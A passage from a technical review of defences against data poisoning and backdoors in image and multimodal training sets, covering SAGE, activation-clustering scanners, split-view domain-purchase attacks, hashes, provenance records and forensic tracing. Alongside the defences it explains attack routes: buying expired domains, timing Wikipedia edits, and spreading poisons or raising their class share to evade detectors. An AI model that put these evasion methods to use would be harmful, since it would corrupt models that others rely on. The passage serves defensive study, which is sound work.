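SAGE also helped less against clean-label backdoors. In each of four attacks, the attacker poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. The "best rival" below is the method with the lowest attack success rate.

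| Attack | Success without defence | Success after SAGE | Accuracy after SAGE | Success after best rival | Accuracy after best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 93% | 4% (activation clustering) | 90% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 95% | 7% (FLARE) | 55% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 95% | 10% (FLARE) | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 7% (FLARE) | 49% |

FLARE, which looks for unusual activity in all of a network's layers, stopped these attacks more completely but ruined the model. SAGE preserved accuracy but left a backdoor that works 46% of the time, which is still dangerous. Han and colleagues don't report how many of the backdoor poisons SAGE found.

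The choice of clean references matters too. With two clean references from every class, two confirmed poisons were enough to find most of the others. When Han and colleagues picked the clean references at random, they needed about five confirmed poisons, and SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. The formula suggests that this happens because, if the references include no clean aeroplane, nothing lowers a clean aeroplane's score, so a slight resemblance to a poison can be enough to flag it.

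SAGE also assumes that the clean references are clean, and Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when one isn't. In the example above, if the "clean dog" is a poison that the inspector missed and its similarity to image A is 0.80, image A's score drops from 0.78 to just under 0.5, and image A stays in the dataset even though it is poisoned. A second confirmed poison would make one such mistake less harmful. But the mistake is likely, because a tenth of the attacked class is poisoned in these tests. Two images picked at random from that class include at least one poison 19% of the time, and inspecting them by eye would hardly lower that figure.

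Han and colleagues also warn that a network trained on CIFAR-100 may work less well on very different pictures, such as medical scans. An attacker who expects this defence could make the poisons less alike, though this would probably weaken the attack. They leave testing against such an attacker for future work. Because the search relies on poisons being alike, a confirmed poison from one attack may not help find poisons from another.

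### Finding the first poison

A confirmed poison can guide the search for others, but someone has to find it first. Han and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments because they had planted the poisons themselves and could pick two.

Looking through random images is a slow way to start. If 1% of the images are poisoned and annotators recognise 14% of those, they have to inspect about 700 images for each poison they catch. If only one image in 10,000 were poisoned, they would have to inspect about 70,000. Even at the 1% rate, with the 9% false alarm rate from the annotator study, they would flag about 65 clean images along with each poison and have no way of telling which of the 66 is the poison. Confirming a poison therefore requires better evidence than visual inspection, such as a comparison with the original file.

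Li and colleagues say that finding even one responsible training image can be "difficult, if not impossible", so they trace the attack back from a misclassified test image. When they started from a known training poison instead, they found 84% of the poisons on CIFAR-100, and removing the flagged images stopped the attack. On CIFAR-10, they found only 8%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Their method estimates how much each training image influenced a prediction, while SAGE compares representations, so a poison that works well as a starting point for one method may work poorly for another.

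For image-caption data, a program may be able to find the first examples. The method in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) starts with a rough screen and treats the 100 most suspicious pairs as its sample of poisons. Across the attacks tested, between 92 and 98 of those pairs were poisoned. A screen used this way doesn't need to find most of the poisons, as long as nearly all of its top-ranked pairs are poisoned.

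## A scanner for chest X-rays that reported nothing on a poisoned dataset

A hospital that buys labelled X-rays is more likely to install an existing tool than to build its own detector. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) presented one in September, an open-source command-line program called aegis-scan. It combines the spectral score with activation clustering, another method from 2018, and writes a report for security staff. It found almost every poisoned image in a test on small chest X-rays. But on a CIFAR-10 dataset with 5,000 poisoned images out of 50,000, neither of its two yes-or-no alarms flagged any images.

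### Splitting each class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that a backdoored network labels clean images by their ordinary content and poisoned ones by their trigger. The network's representations of the two kinds of image should therefore form separate groups within the target class.

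In aegis-scan, the method has four steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the representation of every image.
2. Within each class, compress every representation to ten numbers, keeping the directions in which the class varies most.
3. Split the class into two groups with k-means. This algorithm picks two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups settle.
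4. Flag every image in the smaller group if that group makes up at most 35% of the class. Otherwise, flag nothing in that class.

The size limit is necessary because k-means always returns two groups, even in a class without poisons, so the warning sign is a lopsided split. Chen and colleagues found that the poisons almost always ended up in the same group, so a class with 15% poisons split about 15 to 85, while clean classes usually split more evenly. TrojanVision's *training_filtering*, a manual page for another research toolbox, also gives 35% as the default limit.

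Some clean classes are lopsided too. Chen and colleagues list the splits for ten clean classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, and in two of them the smaller group held only 30% of the examples. A 35% limit would have flagged both, and a 40% limit would have flagged four of the ten. They preferred a slower check, which retrains the network without the suspicious group and then classifies the images in it. If most come out as some other class, their labels were probably wrong. (This wouldn't help with clean-label poisons.)

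### Combining the two detectors

For each image, aegis-scan converts the spectral score into a rank s within the image's class, from 0 for the least unusual image to 1 for the most unusual. Let f be 1 if clustering flags the image and 0 if it doesn't. The combined score is

g = ½s + ½f.

Images that clustering flags score at least 0.5, and all others score at most 0.5. The combined ranking therefore puts the flagged images first, and the spectral score only sets the order within each group.

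The tool also has a stricter alarm that goes off only when clustering flags an image and the image's spectral rank is in the top tenth of its class. Tamang prints the full report for one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images. Clustering alone caught all 235 without a false alarm. The stricter alarm caught 145, so recall fell from 100% to 61.7%, and precision couldn't improve because it was already 100%.

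The agreement rule itself caused the loss. The poisoned class had 1,449 images, so its top tenth held 145, all of them poisons. When poisons make up more than a tenth of a class, the rule must miss some, however well both detectors work. If they make up a third of the class, it can catch at most 30% of them.

### Forty runs on two datasets

The X-rays come from PneumoniaMNIST, which *MedMNIST v2* describes as 5,856 chest X-rays of children, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and labelled as pneumonia or normal. Tamang used 4,708 of them for training and used CIFAR-10 as the second dataset. The attack added a white 3-by-3 square near the bottom-right corner of some images and changed their labels to a target class. For the X-rays, the target class was "normal", so the backdoor makes the network classify a child with pneumonia as healthy.

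Poisoned images made up 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset, and Tamang trained five networks for each percentage. The table gives the averages for the poisoned datasets.

| Dataset, poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success | Recall, clustering | AUC, spectral | AUC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
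| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisons on average at every poisoning rate. Tamang leaves open whether the combined score improves on clustering alone, but it appears not to. At a poisoning rate of 10%, clustering flagged 99.5% of the poisons and no clean images. If ties count as half, that flag alone has an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.996 for the combined score.

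These were easy conditions. The trigger was a single conspicuous square, the labels were wrong, and the images were far smaller than hospital scans. One author ran all the experiments and didn't test any attack designed to evade detectors.

### More poison, no alarm

At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, yet clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. Tamang proposes that the 35% limit was the cause. Let q be the target class's original share of the dataset and p the poisoning rate. After the attack, the poisoned share of the class is

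p / (q + p).

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so q is 10%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 2,500 poisoned images join 5,000 clean ones and make up 33% of the class, just below the limit. At 10%, 5,000 poisoned images join 5,000 clean ones and make up 50%. If k-means separates the two groups, neither is small enough for the rule to flag, so the tool treats the class as clean.

Even at 5%, the margin was small. The rule applied only if the smaller group held at most 2,625 of the 7,500 images. That group contained about 2,400 poisoned images, so about 226 clean images in it would have been enough to prevent the alarm.

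Tamang didn't inspect the groups at 10% and so can't confirm that k-means had separated the poisons. But Guo, Tondi and Barni had already seen the same failure on MNIST in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), using a size limit they chose from clean data. When poisons made up 5% of a class, clustering caught only 10% of them. At 26% it caught 99%. At 36% it caught none, although the AUC of 0.998 shows that the two groups still separated poisons from clean images almost perfectly. At 55% the AUC fell to 0.001 because the smaller group was now the clean one. Guo and colleagues found no size limit that worked for every share of poisons.

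A comparison on CIFAR-10 also suggests that the poisoned share of the class matters. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) poisoned 10% of the dataset with a patch trigger and a single target class, and clustering flagged nothing. When they spread patch poisons over five target classes, clustering caught 97% of the poisoned images.

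Huang and colleagues consider poisoning rates as high as 10% unrealistic in practice. But this rule depends on the poisons' share of a class, not of the whole dataset. Poisons make up more than 35% of a class once their number exceeds 54% (0.35/0.65) of the number of clean images. In an ImageNet class of about 1,280 images, that takes roughly 690 poisons, or 0.05% of the dataset. For a rare disease with 100 scans, it takes 54.

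An attack like this also enlarges the target class, which a defender can notice by counting labels. In Tamang's test, the target class had grown to 10,000 images, while the other nine averaged about 4,400. Counting only helps if the defender knows how large each class should be.

### Why the spectral score failed too

The spectral score has no 35% limit, and Tamang describes its collapse to an AUC of 0.545 as unexplained. Geometry probably explains it. The score is the squared distance from the class average along one direction. If poisons make up a share ε of the class, the average lies a fraction ε of the way from the centre of the clean images to the centre of the poisons, so the poisons' centre is (1 − ε)/ε times as far from the average as the clean centre is. In the CIFAR-10 tests, that is ten times as far at a poisoning rate of 1%, twice as far at 5%, and equally far at 10%, where the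 two groups get similar scores. The lemma by Tran and colleagues assumes that poisons make up less than half of the class.

Converting the scores to ranks within each class lowers the AUC further. The most unusual image in a clean class gets the same rank as the most unusual image in the poisoned class, so clean images from other classes compete with the poisons. Even if every poison outranks every clean image in its own class, the AUC can only reach

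1 − wε/2,

where w is the share of clean images that belong to other classes. For the X-rays at a poisoning rate of 5%, this ceiling is 0.941, and Tamang measured 0.940. The spectral score had apparently ranked the poisons almost perfectly within their class, and the conversion made it look worse. For CIFAR-10 at 10%, the ceiling is 0.778, so the conversion explains only part of the drop to 0.545.

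Both detectors rely on poisons being a minority of the class, so combining them gave no protection once poisons were no longer a minority. Other scores can fail more completely. Huang and colleagues tested one that estimates the local dimension of the data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, its AUC was 0.0, meaning that every poison ranked below every clean image.

Guo and colleagues avoid the size rule by testing how a group affects the network's predictions. They take the difference between the group's average representation and the average for verified clean images of the same class. They add this difference to the representations of clean images from other classes, and flag the group if enough of those images switch to the suspect class. On MNIST with a patch trigger, this caught 91% of the poisoned images when they made up 2.5% of the class and all of them when they made up 55%, while flagging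 about 5% of the clean images. The defender needs verified clean images of every class.

### Alarms on clean data

Tamang also scanned both datasets without adding any poisons. Clustering flagged no X-rays in any of the five runs. On CIFAR-10, three runs flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images, or 3.5% and 3.0% of the dataset. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

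Tamang has no firm explanation for these false alarms. The numbers are consistent with a single clean class of 5,000 images splitting about 35 to 65 in one run and 30 to 70 in the other, much like the lopsided clean classes that Chen and colleagues reported. The agreement rule also flagged some clean images in the same two runs.

On CIFAR-10, clustering flagged nothing in all five runs with 10% poisoning, but in only three of the five runs without poison. Five runs are too few to show that finding nothing indicates heavy poisoning, but they give a user no reason to think it indicates clean data, unless something else rules out a heavily poisoned class.

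### What a scan report should state

The report that Tamang prints gives an AUC of 1.000 and a recall of 100% in its headline. The tool could calculate these figures only because Tamang had planted the poisons. Similarly, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library (*art.defences.detector.poison*), which includes versions of both detectors, counts hits and misses only when the user specifies which images are poisoned. A scan report on a supplier's dataset can therefore give recall only from earlier tests.

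The aegis-scan report also refers to entries in two security frameworks. That text is the same for every run, so it contains no evidence about the dataset. The failures above suggest that the report would be more useful with the contents below, shown with the CIFAR-10 results.

| The report should state | For aegis-scan on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Attacks tested | One white 3-by-3 square with changed labels; no clean-label poisons and no faint triggers |
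| Poisoning rates tested, with recall | 9% of the target class: 92%; 33%: 96%; 50%: 0% |
| Threshold rule | Flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class, so it can miss a heavily poisoned class entirely |
| False alarms on clean data | About 3% of images in two of five runs, none in the other three |
| Result of this scan | No image met the flagging rule; this does not rule out poisons |

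The poisoning rates should appear as shares of a class, because poisoning 10% of the dataset meant poisoning 28% of the target class for the X-rays and 50% for CIFAR-10. They should also cover a wide range. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies poisoned program code, points out that researchers often fix the poisoning rate in advance, although a real defender doesn't know it. Recall at one favourable rate would therefore be of little use to the user.

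Listing the sizes of both groups in every class would help readers see which classes came close to the limit. It wouldn't expose a class that is half poisoned, because such a class splits about as evenly as many clean ones. For the same reason, it is more accurate to report that "no image met the flagging rule" than that "the dataset is clean". Only the first statement would have been true of the CIFAR-10 dataset with 5,000 poisons.

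## Datasets from outside suppliers: where screening fits

A hospital that buys X-rays receives the image files, but developers who train on web images often receive only a list of links with captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs keep the publisher from distributing the images. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later, from whoever owns the web addresses by then.

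### Buying the domains behind a dataset

If a website's owner stops paying the registration fee for its domain name, anyone else can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. The dataset's published list still contains the link and its original caption, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new picture. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different pictures at the same link.

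In 2022 they looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The last column of the table gives a lower limit on the share of images an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
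| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The first 0.01% is much cheaper because an attacker can start with inexpensive domains that host many images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for $60 a year.

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the links had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

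An attacker who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions, so to make a model mistake a certain photograph for a basketball, the attacker must find links for sale whose captions already mention basketballs. Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing only the images is enough. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The model assigned the chosen photograph to the attacker's class 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

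The attack also requires people to keep downloading old datasets. To measure this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted at least 10 downloads of LAION-400M and 29 of CC3M per month, and more than 800 across all the datasets during the study. They also looked for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures, which would suggest that somebody had already carried out the attack. They found one in CC3M, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

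After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, began to include a cryptographic hash for each image. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. COYO-700M isn't among the six, and three large collections released after the first version of the paper didn't have hashes either. The shares and prices in the table will have changed by 2026, since domains keep expiring, but the weakness remains wherever users download images from links without checking them.

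### What hashes, provenance records and outlier scores each miss

Outlier screening is only one of three checks that a buyer of data can make.

| Question | Tool | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that the publisher released? | Cryptographic hash | A poison that was in the file when the publisher computed the hash |
| Who supplied it, and who has changed it since? | Provenance record | A poison that the recorded supplier added |
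| Does its content look abnormal? | Outlier score | A poison that looks ordinary to the screening network |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the function these datasets use, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. The downloading program computes the hash of each picture it receives, compares it with the published hash and discards the picture if they differ.

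Checking each downloaded picture against a cryptographic hash stops split-view poisoning, provided that the publisher computed the hash before the attacker swapped the picture. But it also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the original CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those were identical to the files from 2018. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often because a website had resized or recompressed them. A perceptual hash, which COYO-700M uses, stays the same after such small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that keeps the old perceptual hash.

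There are too many changed images for the defender to keep and inspect them. Carlini and colleagues compared representations of the LAION-400M images from the original release with those from August 2022 and found that about 183 million of the 408 million had changed. If an attacker had swapped 41,000 of them, only about one in 4,500 changed images would be poisoned.

Hashes also have to cover the images themselves, and whoever downloads the data has to check them. One LAION release included hashes of the link and the caption but not of the image. Two collections of face photographs included image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one checked them.

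Even when used correctly, a hash cannot reveal poison that was already in the data when the hash was computed. Wikipedia, which many datasets draw on, publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month, and its software copies them in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore make a malicious edit shortly before the software reaches the page. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot, and users who check the snapshot's hash would confirm only that they all have the same poisoned copy. Carlini and colleagues estimate that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower. They suggest holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the moderators' corrections before release.

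The LAION-400M hashes may have a similar weakness. Nobody had saved the original image files, only representations of them. If the hashes come from a later download, a match shows only that a file is the same as what its link returned on the day of that download.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies recommend logging the origin of data and every later change in a provenance record that nobody can alter undetected. Even a permanent crop or resize should get its own entry in the record. The original supplier digitally signs the first version of the data, and anyone who changes it signs the new version. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check.

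An image can have a complete provenance record and still be poisoned. If a contractor pastes a patch onto photographs of lorries, captions them "banana" and signs the batch, the signature is valid and the hashes match. Only a check of the content might catch these pictures. Once a screen or an incident has raised suspicion, the defender can use the record to find other pictures from the same contractor.

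Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that an attacker can get around a screen by breaking into the server after the screen has run and before training begins. The defender should therefore hash the data again after screening and compare the hashes just before training. The NSA similarly advises checking the database's certificate at the start of each training run and aborting the run if the check fails.

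### Counting flags by supplier

Provenance records can make a weak screen much more useful because they let the defender count flags by supplier. A hypothetical project buys 50,000 images from each of 20 suppliers. One batch contains 500 poisoned images and the other 19 contain none. The screen has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%.

A clean batch should produce about 500 flags, and the poisoned batch about 795, from 300 poisons and 495 clean images. The count for a clean batch varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(50,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 22. The poisoned batch's count is therefore about 13 standard deviations above the clean batches' average, which is far too many to be chance.

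The same screen does badly if the defender looks only at individual images. Across all 20 batches, it flags 10,295 images, of which only 300 (2.9%) are poisons. Deleting every flagged image would leave 200 poisons in the data, which is enough for some backdoors.

Quarantining the whole batch removes those 200 as well. It also removes 49,500 clean images, about 5% of the data, but the project can put them back if the supplier has a good explanation. Reviewers can check all 795 flagged images in the suspicious batch, 38% of which are poisons, in 2.2 hours at ten seconds each, compared with 29 hours for the flagged images from every supplier.

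The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. With recall r and false positive rate f, a batch of n images that contains m poisons produces on average

m(r − f)

more flags than a clean batch of the same size. The batch stands out if this excess is several times larger than √(n·f(1 − f)), the ordinary variation. The table applies the rule to the example.

| Poisons in the batch | Expected flags | Excess | Excess in standard deviations | Poisons missed |
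|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 795 | 295 | 13.3 | 200 |
| 190 | 612 | 112 | 5.0 | 76 |
| 100 | 559 | 59 | 2.7 | 40 |
| 10 | 506 | 6 | 0.3 | 4 |

If the project investigates every supplier whose flag count is more than three standard deviations above 500, there is about a 2.5% chance that it will investigate any of the 19 clean suppliers. A batch with 113 poisons has an even chance of exceeding that threshold, and one with 190 will almost always exceed it. Ten poisons add six flags, too few to distinguish from chance variation. Counting flags can therefore expose a backdoor that needs hundreds of poisoned images, but not a targeted attack that needs a handful.

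So far the example has assumed that clean images from every supplier are equally likely to trigger the screen, but real suppliers differ in content. If one photographs products on a white background and another photographs streets at night, the second will probably have more unusual images, and so more flags, even if none of them are poisoned.

Suppose the false positive rate differs between suppliers with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so that for most of them it lies between 0.7% and 1.3%. This alone gives the flag counts a standard deviation of 150, and the batch with 500 poisons is now only about two standard deviations above average. The chance that at least one of the 19 clean suppliers reaches 795 flags is about 40%. Real differences can be much larger, as *TraceGuard*'s uneven deletions from three poison-free collections showed.

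It would be fairer to compare each delivery with the same supplier's earlier ones, or to compare only images of the same class taken under similar conditions. This reduces the noise, but it doesn't help if a supplier's deliveries contained poisons from the beginning, because the defender would treat the poisoned level as normal.

The way the defender sets the threshold can also ruin the comparison between suppliers. If the screen flags the most unusual 1% of each batch separately, every supplier gets exactly 500 flags, whatever the batches contain. The screen therefore has to use a single threshold for all suppliers.

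An attacker who expects this kind of counting can spread the poisons out. If the 500 poisons arrive through 20 accounts that look like independent suppliers, each batch contains 25 of them and has about 15 extra flags, well within the ordinary variation. The total would still be 295 flags too high, but the project would notice only if it knew the screen's false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. A high count also doesn't prove bad intent, as the 798 flagged birthday cakes in CC3M showed.

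### What official guidance asks for

NSA and its partners advise developers to run anomaly detection before training "to identify and remove malicious or suspicious data points", on the grounds that poisoned inputs form statistically deviant patterns. They don't specify an algorithm, a threshold, how many poisons a screen should catch or how many clean images it may lose. A developer could therefore follow the recommendation with a tool that catches almost every white square but misses almost all correctly labelled poisons.

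The same document is more cautious about training data for large general-purpose models. It says that prescribing precise filtering methods is impractical and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, those who curate the data or build the models should describe their filters and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. This request is more useful to a buyer than the general advice to detect anomalies, because test results can show which attacks and poisoning rates the developer tried.

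They also suggest that buyers require suppliers of datasets and models to provide a formal certificate stating that their systems are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" limits the certificate's value, since a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

The agencies propose a consensus rule for data crawled from the open web, where no trusted original exists. A developer could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. The rule would presumably also exclude most rare pictures, which appear on only one site. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data properly not to use it for now.

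In the experiments on text and image models, adding clean data did little to weaken an attack that already had enough poisons. This conflicts with their recommendation that, when there are few poisons, clean data be added to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them.

NIST published its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, two months before the NSA guide. It classifies attacks and defences but doesn't set a standard for screening. NIST warns that outlier detection works less well against stealthy attacks with few poisoned samples, a useful correction to the more confident passage in the NSA guide.

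In March 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States released a revised guide to AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists a section on quarantining and testing data among the main additions. The full guide, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also publishes under the same title, advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to internal systems only after it has reached "a base level of security".

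Isolation works well against malware, which can do harm as soon as someone opens a file. A poisoned image does nothing until a model trains on it, so quarantine helps only if the tests find the poison or the delay gives someone time to discover it another way. The guide doesn't specify how to test for poisoning or what result would count as a pass. It says that preventive measures are often more effective than detection for risks in data, and it recommends trusted sources, hashes, signatures and provenance records. It also warns that a hash or signature can't reveal changes made before publication.

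The agencies treat poisoning as something that already happens. The 2026 guide states that joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that adversaries are poisoning training data, and it links to the 2025 guide. The 2025 guide calls the web-dataset attacks a viable threat and explains how they work, but it doesn't describe an incident. The 2026 guide also mentions 2025 research that found several organisations had been victims, but it doesn't name the organisations.

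In November 2026, a Microsoft team warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model files can lead AI coding agents to run an attacker's commands. These agents work with code rather than images, but their developers face the same problem of relying on outside training data.

### Tracing an attack back to its source

A defender who has noticed an attack has an input that triggers the wrong answer, which is not available during screening. Shan and colleagues use this input to search the training data for the images responsible. The defender needs the trained model, the complete training set, the exact input x and the model's wrong answer y. The search rules out harmless images until only the poisoned ones remain.

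1. For every training image, estimate how the model's last layer would have to change for the model to forget that image. "Forgetting" here means giving every class the same probability. Images that taught the model similar things require similar changes.
2. Use these estimated changes to split the images into two groups with k-means.
3. Take one group and briefly retrain the model to forget it, while keeping its answers on all the other training images.
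4. Give the retrained model the attack input again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the group is innocent, and the defender rules it out.
5. Split the images that are still under suspicion, and repeat until no more groups can be ruled out.

The test in step 4 compares two losses. If F is the original model and F⁻ the model that has forgotten the group, the group is innocent when

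ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y),

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. In a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the loss was 0.09 for the original model, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. After the model forgot an innocent group, the loss fell to 0.02, or 98%. After it forgot a group of poisons, the loss jumped to 6.91, or about 0.1%. Forgetting clean images makes the attack slightly stronger because the poisons then make up a larger share of what the model has learned.

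A poisoned image can't pass this test just by looking typical, because the test doesn't depend on how unusual an image looks. Testing whole groups of images also matters, because a single poisoned image may have almost no effect on the model even when hundreds together determine its output.

Shan and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 successful attack inputs for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. For comparison, they applied existing detectors to the same poisoned datasets. Each cell of the table gives precision, then recall.

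| Attack | Tracing | Existing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% / 98.9% | 95.3% / 92.4% (spectral score) |
| Patch backdoor, ImageNet | 99.1% / 99.1% | 96.0% / 93.7% (spectral score) |
| Glasses as a trigger, face photographs | 99.5% / 97.1% | 43.2% / 67.4% (spectral score) |
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% / 96.8% | 36.1% / 74.3% (Deep k-NN) |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% / 96.8% | 49.3% / 53.9% (Deep k-NN) |

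Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% across all nine combinations. The advantage over the older detectors is small for conspicuous patches and large for the correctly labelled poisons in the last two rows. A search took 11 minutes for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and about three and a half hours for a collection of 2.6 million face photographs.

The backdoor tests on images used a poisoning rate of 10%, which is very high, so they don't show how precise the search would be for a rare backdoor. The clean-label attacks used fewer poisons, and the search remained precise.

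The poisons that the search missed seem to have mattered little. In the attack with glasses as the trigger, Shan and colleagues deleted them and retrained the model, and the attack success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of poisons was deleted at random. This supports the idea that the 57 poisons left among the CIFAR-10 birds may have been harmless partly because the network had learned little from them, though that case involved a different attack and detector.

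Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who try to defeat the search, for example by making the poisons resemble clean images or by adding harmless images that fill the gap between the poisoned and clean groups. In their reported results for attacks that still worked, precision and recall stayed above 92%. Disguising the poisons mostly weakened the attack itself. In one face-recognition attack, moving the poisons closer to the clean images cut the attack success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while precision only fell from 99.5% to 95.9%.

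High precision matters more here than in a screen, because the result may lead to an accusation. In the example with 20 suppliers, a search with the lowest precision and recall in these tests would find 484 of the 500 poisons and wrongly include about eight clean images. With provenance records, the project could trace nearly all of these roughly 492 images to a single supplier, which it could not do otherwise.

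If tracing stays accurate for an attack of only ten poisoned images, it might even find their supplier, which counting flags cannot do. The traced images can also serve as the confirmed poisons that SAGE needs to find others. Han and colleagues name forensics and incident response among the likely sources of such examples.

But tracing starts only after somebody notices that an attack has succeeded. If the attack makes a car misread a stop sign, the harm has already been done. Each search covers only the attack behind the observed error, so poisoned images from unrelated attacks stay in the data. The organisation must also have kept the training set, the provenance records and the input that caused the error. If the dataset is a list of links, the organisation must have saved the downloaded images, since the links may later return different ones.

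In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train on their own images and send only changes to a shared model, so the organiser has no training set to screen. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents the first method for this setting, which tries to identify the participants responsible for an attack rather than individual poisoned images.
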